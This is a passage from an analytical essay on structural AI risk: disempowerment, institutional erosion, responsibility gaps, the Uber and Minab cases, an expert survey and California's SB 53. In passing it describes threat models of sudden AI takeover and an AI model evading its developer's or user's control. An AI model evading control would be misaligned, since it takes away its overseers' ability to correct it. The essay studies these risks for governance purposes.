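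A remedy in one part of society can also create a weakness in another. If AI took most jobs, the obvious response would be to tax AI profits and share out the money. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. In the invented example, the government that collects 100 from AI companies could pay every citizen generously, but it could also threaten to stop. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people have protected themselves from the market by relying more on the state. Revolt, the traditional last resort, could also become harder if AI helped the state predict unrest and replaced police who might have refused to suppress it.

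A governance failure requires something that governance could feasibly have done. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. If no such plan exists, the process would be a catastrophe caused by AI but not a failure of governance. Those who call this a governance failure can answer that governments could have acted earlier, before they lost the ability or the will. That is plausible, but the early stages might look like success. Kulveit and colleagues describe a phase of "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer and public services improve while people's share of influence shrinks. A government would have to give up some of that prosperity to prevent a danger that few voters could see.

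Premise 2 fits the ten banks less well. Their supervisors couldn't bind one another even before any bank had AI, so AI made the lack of a check more dangerous but didn't weaken an existing one. The argument is therefore stronger for gradual disempowerment than for a financial crash.

### Harm from AI used as designed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI does harm by replacing people. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI also damages institutions whose staff keep their jobs. They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law, journalism or higher education, rather than particular courts or newspapers. They reject the idea that AI is a neutral tool that people may use well or badly, and attribute the harm to AI "used according to its design".

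They explain this with the concept of an affordance, a property of a thing that invites certain uses, as a mug invites someone to lift it and drink. Hartzog and Silbey attribute three destructive affordances to AI:

- It invites people to hand over skilled work, so they lose expertise and stop passing it on to colleagues.
- It removes the points in a decision at which someone might stop to think or object. When an insurer's AI filter rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the cost has gone up, and not whether there was a good reason.
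- It isolates people by taking the place of dealings with colleagues, which institutions rely on for trust and common purpose.

Hartzog and Silbey illustrate the value of people who can object with the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack to his superiors. The warning was a system error. They think AI can't show that kind of moral courage because it has nothing at stake.

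Parts of Hartzog and Silbey's case are outdated, such as the claim that AI rarely produces original ideas. But their argument about expertise doesn't depend on that claim. If AI is unreliable, people waste time fixing its mistakes, and if it is reliable, they get less practice. Better AI would make the loss of practice worse. The evidence that this will destroy institutions is much weaker. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. About half of the recipients thought less of the sender's ability, and 42% thought the sender less trustworthy. This shows that careless use of AI annoys colleagues, but it falls far short of showing that AI is a "death sentence" for institutions, as their abstract claims.

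They also qualify their conclusion by writing about the "current design" of AI and predicting social dissolution "absent rules" that limit its spread. If rules could prevent the destruction, even this strong case against the technology depends on governance failing to provide them.

The political theorist Langdon Winner made an older version of this argument in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He was responding to the view that technology itself doesn't matter, only "the social or economic system in which it is embedded". Winner found "obvious wisdom" in this view but thought it incomplete, because a technology can have political properties of its own.

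Sometimes a technology's design favours one group over another. Winner's example is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It was expensive and suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted against the small growers. In other cases, a technology may require a certain kind of authority whatever its design. An atomic bomb is so dangerous that any society with one needs a strict chain of command to control it.

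The harvester is a good precedent for structural harm, since it worked as intended and nobody set out to ruin anyone. It is less clear whether AI resembles the harvester or the bomb. If AI is like the harvester, changing its design or ownership could change its effects on institutions. If it is like the bomb, using it at all causes the damage, and only limits on its use would help. Hartzog and Silbey lean towards the bomb comparison when they call these affordances "inevitable" once AI is everywhere, and towards the harvester comparison when they blame AI's current design.

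### Would any cheap substitute do the same?

Rentier states became independent of their taxpayers without AI, and employers have long replaced striking workers with outsiders. Perhaps the danger comes from cheap substitutes for people in general, and AI is only the latest. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, accepts that all general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, have wide indirect effects, and links the first coal-fired power plants to the military equipment of the Second World War. AI companies could also drift towards failure while completing all their safety procedures. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that such drift may occur however capable their systems become, through organisational habits that also preceded earlier technological disasters.

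The reply is that earlier substitutes replaced people in one role at a time. Oil can replace a state's tax revenue, but the state still needs people to staff its ministries and its army. Strikebreakers are people and can go on strike themselves. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, add that past machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones. AI may eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the work they would otherwise have moved to. A substitute that could do almost any job, cheaply and in unlimited numbers, would just be AI, as with the imaginary contractors in the substitution test.

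So the objection works against some structural harms but not others. An AI company that gradually relaxes its standards is behaving much as a chemical company might, and AI explains little of that behavior. But disempowerment across the economy, the state and culture together has no close precedent in any other technology. Even when a technology isn't the only cause of a mechanism, the mechanism can be named after it. Political scientists speak of an "oil curse", although diamonds can have a similar effect and good institutions may prevent both.

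### How much more likely, and compared with what?

Premise 3 depends heavily on the word "substantially". AI might slightly raise the chances of war, divorce and traffic jams, and a category that included them all would be useless. One way to set a limit is to ask what fraction of a disaster's probability depends on AI:

Fraction that depends on AI = (P(disaster with AI) − P(disaster without AI)) / P(disaster with AI)

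Here are three disasters with invented probabilities:

| Disaster | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Fraction that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten banks collapse | 0% | 5% | 5 points | 100% |
| A severe pandemic | 20% | 24% | 4 points | 17% |
| People permanently lose influence over the state | 0.2% | 1% | 0.8 points | 80% |

One reasonable rule is to call something an AI risk if the fraction is above one half, which happens whenever AI more than doubles the probability. Some American courts have used the same threshold to decide whether a chemical probably caused a plaintiff's illness. By this rule, the bank collapse and the loss of influence are AI risks, and the pandemic isn't. That keeps the category manageable. But AI adds five times as many percentage points to the chance of a pandemic as to the chance that people lose influence, so someone who wanted to prevent as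 many disasters as possible might work on the pandemic first.

The fraction is not a share of the blame, since the missing cap would also score 100% for the ten banks.

The probability without AI is the hardest figure to supply. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, raised this problem in a reply to Hartzog and Silbey, whose abstract appears in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. He asks what AI is supposed to be worse than. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but Perlman thinks they mostly compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to be. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between flawed help from AI and no help, and in that case it would be misleading to compare AI with a competent lawyer.

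The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026. Horwitz considers the question somewhat beside the point, because the value of Hartzog and Silbey's article lies in its attention to norms and roles. But Horwitz thinks those norms were failing before AI arrived. In 2020, New York Times reporters objected to decisions by the paper's opinion editor, James Bennet, even though his section was separate from theirs, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz suggests that AI may be "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire".

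The accelerant analogy doesn't refute premise 3. If firefighters would have saved the house without the accelerant, then whoever poured it made the loss much more likely. If the house would have burned down anyway, the accelerant only made it burn down sooner. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether institutions would have recovered without AI, and neither paper has much evidence on that.

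In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) compares the accidents AI might cause with those people already cause. AI makes accidents worse only if it does more harm than whatever it replaces, and Bales sees two ways this could happen. AI might make more errors than people but be so cheap that companies use it anyway. Or it might make fewer errors but much larger ones, because many systems depend on it. For example, if people make 100 errors that each do 1 unit of harm, and AI makes 10 that each do 20 units, AI makes a tenth as many errors but does twice as much harm.

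Bales applies the same reasoning to a society in which AI makes most of the important decisions. Governments already pursue GDP at the expense of things that are harder to measure, so it isn't enough to say that AI would too. Bales gives four reasons why AI could make things worse. It could concentrate power so that fewer people benefit. Human preferences could have less influence over what happens. More capable systems could do harm on a larger scale. And nobody has lived in such a society, so people should be more open to the possibility of unprecedented harm.

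These are decent reasons to think that AI could raise the probability of catastrophe, but they don't show by how much. Bales deliberately concentrates on scenarios that go badly and mostly sets aside AI's benefits, such as better defence against cyberattacks. He compares this to engineers looking for ways a space mission might fail, where such a focus is normal. But premise 3 depends on AI's net effect on the probability of catastrophe, and AI could prevent some catastrophes while causing others.

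### Hiding the people who chose it

A sentence such as "AI is eroding the rule of law" leaves out whoever bought the system and decided where to use it. The view Winner criticised was deservedly popular because it directed attention to those people. Talk of incentives can also obscure their role. Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers "will soon face pressures" to reduce human involvement, but a minister who gives in to pressure has still made a decision.

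Naming a technology as a cause doesn't have to excuse the people who make or use it, though. People who blame asbestos for their lung disease have sued its manufacturers for decades. Hartzog and Silbey name the users of AI as well as the technology. One of their main examples is DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, which they say used AI to monitor government employees and combine data that agencies had kept separate for privacy reasons.

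AI may also make it harder to find out who made a decision, whatever label people use. Hartzog and Silbey discuss work by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson on "ethics sinks", bureaucratic arrangements that leave nobody accountable for a decision. If an official can say that the system rejected a claim, and the system's developer can say that the official was free to overrule it, the person whose claim failed has nobody to complain to. Hiding responsibility in this way is one of the harms that premise 2 predicts, not only a fault of the AI label.

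### Positions that accept both labels

Some writers describe catastrophes that require both AI and weak institutions. Their accounts fit both labels, AI risk and governance failure, though they don't set out to choose between them.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk. On the decisive hypothesis, a catastrophe is a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks, gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The trigger could be something modest from outside AI, such as an ordinary recession or epidemic. If society is like Woodward's malnourished patient, AI in Kasirzadeh's account is more like the malnutrition than the infection.

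Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view can reconcile people who seemed to disagree about AI. In 2023, for instance, Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns about existential risk "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on AI's present harms. If present harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, the two concerns are less separate than Hinton suggested. But both sides of that disagreement worry about AI. Someone who thinks the underlying problem is bad government could accept this account and still say that stronger institutions would have withstood the harms.

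Bales has a similar model but says more about how the harms combine. In this model, AI causes a polycrisis, which is a set of crises that make one another worse. Several distinct harms interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and together they could amount to an existential catastrophe. For example, if disinformation alone would do 10 units of damage and cyberattacks alone another 10, the two together might do 50, because people would no longer believe official warnings about the attacks. Bales argues only that this model is plausible enough to investigate.

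The harms interact mostly by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Constant emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid did to British hospitals at its peaks. Rich people could protect themselves from the harms and lose interest in fixing them. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is. Most people would call it a failure of governance when a powerful elite ignores a crisis, yet Bales counts this among the ways AI leads to catastrophe. Bales concedes that interactions can also help. A dramatic accident might persuade governments to regulate AI and so reduce its other harms.

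Kilian comes closest to building both labels into a classification, with three classes of structural risk:

| Class | What comes first | One of Kilian's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent structural causes | Social or economic conditions | Competition leads a company to release an untested, misaligned model |
| Antecedent AI system causes | An AI system | Social media algorithms push users towards more extreme views |
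| Deleterious feedback loops | Neither | Companies and states race each other to develop AI |

The classes are hard to apply. Kilian puts AI's gradual narrowing of human choices under structural causes, because incentives lead people to adopt the systems. But the classification puts social media algorithms that narrow people's choices under AI system causes, even though companies had incentives to adopt them too. Kilian admits that the classification has "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since an interaction in one class sets off interactions in the others.

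Feedback loops are the most useful of the three classes here. In Kilian's account, China merged civilian and military research, which increased American distrust, and the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions created a black market and sped up Chinese chip production. Distrust of this kind leads to more investment and risk-taking on both sides. The countries could interrupt the loop at any point where they had enough influence, without settling who started it, and the best point might not be where it began.

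### Which label should guide action?

Structural AI catastrophes can reasonably be called both AI risks and failures of governance, since neither argument gives a good reason to exclude the other label. But using both labels doesn't settle whether a government should spend its next million on safer AI systems or on better regulators.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends asking a more practical question, which is how much a given risk would fall if people changed the incentives of those involved, compared with other interventions. According to the figures for the ten banks, an enforced cap would reduce the risk more than better alignment would. Someone who accepts those figures can therefore prefer the cap without deciding whether to call the risk an AI risk or a failure of governance.

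Nobody can yet supply such figures for gradual disempowerment, and whether people call it an AI risk or a governance failure may influence which ones they collect. Kulveit and colleagues want economists to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. A statistics office would have little reason to gather either number if it saw disempowerment as an ordinary failure of governance. An AI laboratory that treated it as an ordinary AI risk might test its own models carefully but never consider how a state would treat citizens if it didn't need their taxes.

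Both labels can therefore be useful, since the AI label helps people notice what is changing and the governance label helps them see who would have to act. Bales's tentative advice, which draws on both, is to limit the concentration of power and protect society's ability to discuss problems and cooperate on them. These aims would be sensible even without AI, but the prospect of AI makes them more urgent because a society that waits may find either one harder to pursue.

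## Who is held responsible under each label

The choice of label affects whom people hold responsible for a catastrophe. "Responsible" has several meanings, though, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not another.

### Causing, deserving blame, paying and fixing

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because of his job, responsible for the wreck because he caused it, and legally responsible because the law could punish him.

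Responsibility for a disaster can mean four things. Causal responsibility means having helped to bring about the harm, which even a storm can do. Blame requires having done wrong without a good excuse. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or accept punishment, and it can exist without blame, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's careless driving. The fourth kind is a duty to fix a problem regardless of who caused it, such as firefighters' duty to put out fires they didn't start.

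If everyone involved with the ten banks saw the collapse coming, the answers might look like this:

| | Helped cause it? | Deserves blame? | Might have to pay? | Should help prevent the next one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank | Yes | Some, especially if it opposed a cap | Depends on the legal test for causation | Yes, by supporting a cap |
| A supervisor | Yes, by doing nothing | Yes, if it never sought an agreement | Rarely, as many countries shield supervisors from lawsuits | Yes, more than anyone else |
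| The AI's supplier | Yes | Little, if the product worked and the buyers knew the danger | Mainly if the product was defective | Yes, by warning buyers and supervisors |
| A depositor | Hardly | No | No | A little, as a voter |

The first column uses the NESS test because the but-for test would clear each bank and each supervisor. People who call the collapse an AI risk will probably look first at the supplier, while those who call it a governance failure will look first at the supervisors. Both may overlook the banks, which decided to delegate and hoped to profit from it.

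### Ten bankers with the same excuse

In a 1980 article, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which would not work for ten banks in ten countries because nobody is in charge of all of them. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats people who objected the same as people who pushed the decision through. He was suspicious of the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway.

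All ten bankers can truthfully offer that excuse, but if we accept it from all of them, we have to conclude that they knowingly ruined a financial system and none of them did anything wrong. It is better to ask what each person could have done alone. A banker could have asked for a cap, and a supervisor could have proposed one to the other nine. The proposal might have failed, but other people's behaviour is no excuse for not making it. A supervisor who tried to find four partners and found only two deserves much less blame than one who never tried, even though the banks collapse in both cases.

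Courts face the same problem when they decide who should pay. Suppose the collapse costs depositors 100 on top of what the banks lose. Under the but-for test, six delegating banks would all be liable. They would have good reason to want a seventh bank to delegate too, because the collapse would then have happened without any one of them, and the test would clear them all.

A court could instead split the bill equally among the banks that delegated, much as some American courts have divided damages among drug makers by market share. With ten banks delegating, each would owe 10. The tenth bank would end up with −17 if it delegated and −10 if it didn't, so it wouldn't delegate. The same reasoning applies to every bank until only five are still delegating. Any share above 3 would be enough, because a bank gains only 3 by delegating. So a rule about who pays can prevent the collapse without settling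 who deserves blame, if the banks expect to have money left to pay.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

We usually hold a machine's maker responsible for its defects and its operator responsible for misusing it. But a machine that keeps learning may come to behave in ways that neither could predict or control. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it would then be unfair to hold either one responsible, which leaves a gap.

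There is no such gap in the case of the ten banks. Their systems did what the owners wanted, and the danger came from so many banks using them. A gap might open in a real market if several systems learned to sell at the same moment and nobody had foreseen it. Even then, a bank could fairly easily foresee that handing its whole loan book to an unpredictable system would be a mistake.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. She named the idea after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

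The ten banks could easily create a moral crumple zone. Suppose each bank has one employee approve its AI's trades at a rate of 2,000 an hour. The employee has less than two seconds for each trade and can't really check any of them, but after the collapse, that employee's name will be on every one. Blaming governance doesn't remove this danger, because a junior inspector who signed off a bank's controls could end up in the same position.

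### Young's shared responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought blame was often the wrong response to structural problems. *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment and can't find another she can afford near her job. She faces homelessness even though the landlords and agents she meets obey the law and some go out of their way to help.

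Young contrasts two models of responsibility. The liability model assigns responsibility for past harm to the people whose wrongful acts caused it, and separates them from everyone else. Under the forward-looking social connection model, everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them, and they can do so only by acting together. Each participant's share depends on how much power they have, how much they benefit, how strong their interest in change is, and how easily they can organise.

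This fits the case of the ten banks quite well, since the bankers broke no rules and only a joint effort could have saved the banks. The supervisors have the most power, and any five of them could organise a cap. The banks benefit from delegation while it lasts. Depositors have a strong interest in change but little power, except as voters.

Young didn't want to blame people who merely took part in an unjust structure, partly because blame makes people defensive. In a foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that this excuses them too easily. If a supervisor has a responsibility to seek an agreement this year and ignores it, then by next year they have failed to do something they should have done. Nussbaum's objection seems right for a danger as well understood as this one. Young's model is a good guide to what the supervisors should do before a collapse, but afterwards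 it would be strange not to blame those who ignored their responsibility.

### Does "accident" or "structural" excuse people?

The choice of words can also affect who gets the blame. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stopped them. He thought calling the result an "accident" would absolve the people who developed and deployed the technology, even though they should have known better. He thought "misuse" was wrong too, because it suggests that someone wanted the disaster, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

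Rohin Shah replied that, for products, the word "accident" invites blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded as if nobody in particular had done wrong. He agreed that "accident" can sound blameless in other settings. Krueger called Shah's argument a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical case against "structural", though he still thought the term often described reality better. He worried that people who avoided it would conclude that AI developers just needed to be more careful, and would miss the incentives that push developers towards less caution.

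Other readers disagreed about whether the word "accident" implies that nobody is to blame. Steven Byrnes gave the example of someone who closes their eyes while driving, on a dare, and accidentally goes through the front door of an IKEA. Nobody would think that driver blameless. He also noted that the official commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu replied that people who work on road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. When someone proposed "recklessness" instead, Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would decide that the warning wasn't about them.

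These arguments rely mostly on how English sounds, so they can't settle how the public understands either word. "Structural" is a fair description in the case of the ten banks, because no single banker could have prevented the collapse. But Shah's concern is serious, because people could easily go from "no banker could have prevented it" to "no banker did anything wrong", which doesn't follow.

### The Uber crash

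Two real cases show how investigators, courts and journalists divide responsibility when AI is involved. Neither is a structural AI catastrophe, because the harm was much smaller and a single organisation could have prevented it. But the disagreements about both cases resemble the dispute over labels.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software recognised that a collision was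 imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had disabled hard emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency brake. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute Uber's decision to pressure on its engineers, who feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Writing nine months before the NTSB finished its investigation, Zwetsloot and Dafoe play down the technical failure. The car detected Herzberg in time to stop but never classified her as a pedestrian.

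The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is in control. The NTSB traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager, and some months earlier it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The investigators also criticised Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

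Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

Vasquez is an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone, since only she was prosecuted for a crash that Uber had made much more likely. The fit isn't perfect, because she would have had a real chance to see Herzberg and brake in time if she had been watching. But Uber had given her alone the tedious job of watching a machine that usually needed no help, and relied on her as its main safeguard.

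Different people were responsible for fixing the problem. The NTSB's job is to prevent the next accident, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It sent recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona and the federal road safety regulator, among others. Vasquez could not change the company's safety culture or the state's rules, so if the country had only prosecuted her, it would have learned very little from the crash.

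### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. Later accounts based on American reporting put the number of children killed at about 120. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times.

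Most accounts agree that American intelligence about the site was outdated. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. The analyst's note never reached the people who needed it, partly because the military's systems didn't share information. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for reform and accountability in the US military.

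Accounts differ more over the people who reviewed the target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the reviewers had no obvious reason to suspect a mistake if their information was old and they didn't compare recent satellite images with earlier ones. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that people had ignored them for "expediency". If CNN's sources are right, those warnings gave the reviewers a reason to doubt the target.

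Other reports emphasize AI more. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Semafor reported that it can condense hours or days of work into minutes. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude helped identify points of interest and did not create targets directly.

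In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal review. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French account of Bloomberg's report, lists faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven as contributing factors. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, adds staff cuts. Both headlines single out AI from several causes, just as Semafor's singles out people.

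Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Amodei's first statement is a weaker defence than it may sound because, as Elish warned, a human with a few minutes and an old file can make the final decision without being able to make it well.

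The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It blamed outdated maps and databases, and the CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. A targeting staff without AI might have made the same error at Minab, but AI may have sped up targeting. If an analyst needed two hours to recheck a target (an invented figure), checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If the military speeds up the selection of targets without hiring more people to check them, it will check each one less carefully. AI could have contributed to the strike in this way even if every part of the software worked as intended.

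*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, treats the case as a failure of governance. It objects that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave harm to civilians, to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Such a rule would apply only after a disaster, so it could not have saved the children at Minab, but it might have prevented a second strike based on equally old intelligence.

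Nobody outside the government can weigh these explanations properly, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI to identify the school as a target. The investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings, though the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. Members of Congress demanded the findings later that month, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

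An official told reporters that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to Egypt Independent. This is probably true, and it describes Thompson's problem of many hands well. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 seems to have done the right thing. Without the findings, the public can't tell who ignored the later warnings, who set the pace or who decided that the systems didn't need to share notes.

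### What 272 experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should be responsible for AI risks before any disaster happens. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous responses. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The study covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and experts rated only the risks they said they knew about.

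For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance actors, such as governments, regulators and standards bodies, received the same ratings for most of them. People affected by AI who don't necessarily use it received only 2 to 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that such people lack the agency and leverage to reduce the risks.

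The experts therefore gave high ratings to the parties that both labels point to. But some ratings are hard to interpret because they combine an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its causal influence. One of the ten supervisors has a strong obligation but little ability to prevent the collapse alone. It might get a 3, and so might the AI's supplier, which has a large causal influence but perhaps a weaker obligation. The ratings also leave out blame and legal liability.

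Some experts disagreed with the majority. One compared AI to a knife and argued that holding manufacturers responsible for stabbings would only lead them to make blunt knives. Another thought that companies that replace call centre staff with chatbots, rather than the chatbots' makers, should look after those workers. An expert on the other side compared AI developers to social media platforms, arguing that platforms are a better place to intervene than the individuals who share false information. The researchers describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, so more data may not resolve it.

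They also warn that when many actors share responsibility, none may end up holding it. Competition discourages developers from being careful and gives them a reason to lobby for weaker rules, so the two groups with the highest ratings could fail together.

The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or something comparably bad. They made one set of estimates assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and another assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

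| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | About 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | About 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | About 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | About 7% |

"Competitive dynamics", which covers races between AI developers or states, fell by more than half, the largest proportional drop in the table. This seems to support the governance label, since the experts appear to think feasible measures would help a lot. One of them wrote that developers could easily calm the race, for example by forming a mutual insurance company to police one another, but was less certain about races between countries.

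But the drop is weak evidence that anyone will calm such races. The second scenario assumes that companies and governments make an effort, but the main difficulty in a collective-action problem is getting them to make one. If we assume that five supervisors have adopted a cap, the ten banks are safe, but that assumption is no evidence that the supervisors will adopt one. The researchers did not ask which measures would work, and they described the scenario only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

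The experts also disagreed about what kind of thing a governance failure is. One gave it a 40% chance of catastrophic harm because it is "a direct cause of other harms", including races and unsafe deployment. Another objected to a question about how vulnerable governance actors are to governance failures, because those actors are responsible for such failures and aren't necessarily hurt by them. A third thought even AI developers are vulnerable, since weak governance exposes each company's employees to reckless rivals.

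The probability an expert gives for governance failure depends partly on whether they regard it as a cause or as a harm in itself. Experts who regard it as a cause have much more to count, because they can include every disaster that better rules would have prevented, even those that also appear under weapons or misalignment. Experts made similar choices about other risks. One raised their estimates for competitive dynamics after deciding that many severe harms could be traced back to them, while another gave a low estimate for lack of transparency because its consequences belonged under other headings. Adding up the 24 probabilities would therefore count some disasters several times.

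The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Some nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Only 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and the 16.6% figure for that category has a 95% interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it had no influence on the analysis. The responsibility ratings are probably more reliable than the probabilities because they require no forecast, but they show only who specialists think has a duty to act, not whether anyone will.

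## Which laws, safety plans and research take structural risks in

Agreement that developers and governments should prevent structural catastrophes achieves little if the laws and safety plans they follow define the danger too narrowly to include them. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to assess the most serious risks from their models. Whether a developer has to consider anything like the collapse of the ten banks depends on a few words in each law's definition of those risks.

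### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

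A database of AI legislation gives the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute" to a large harm. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

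- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The ten banks meet most of these conditions:

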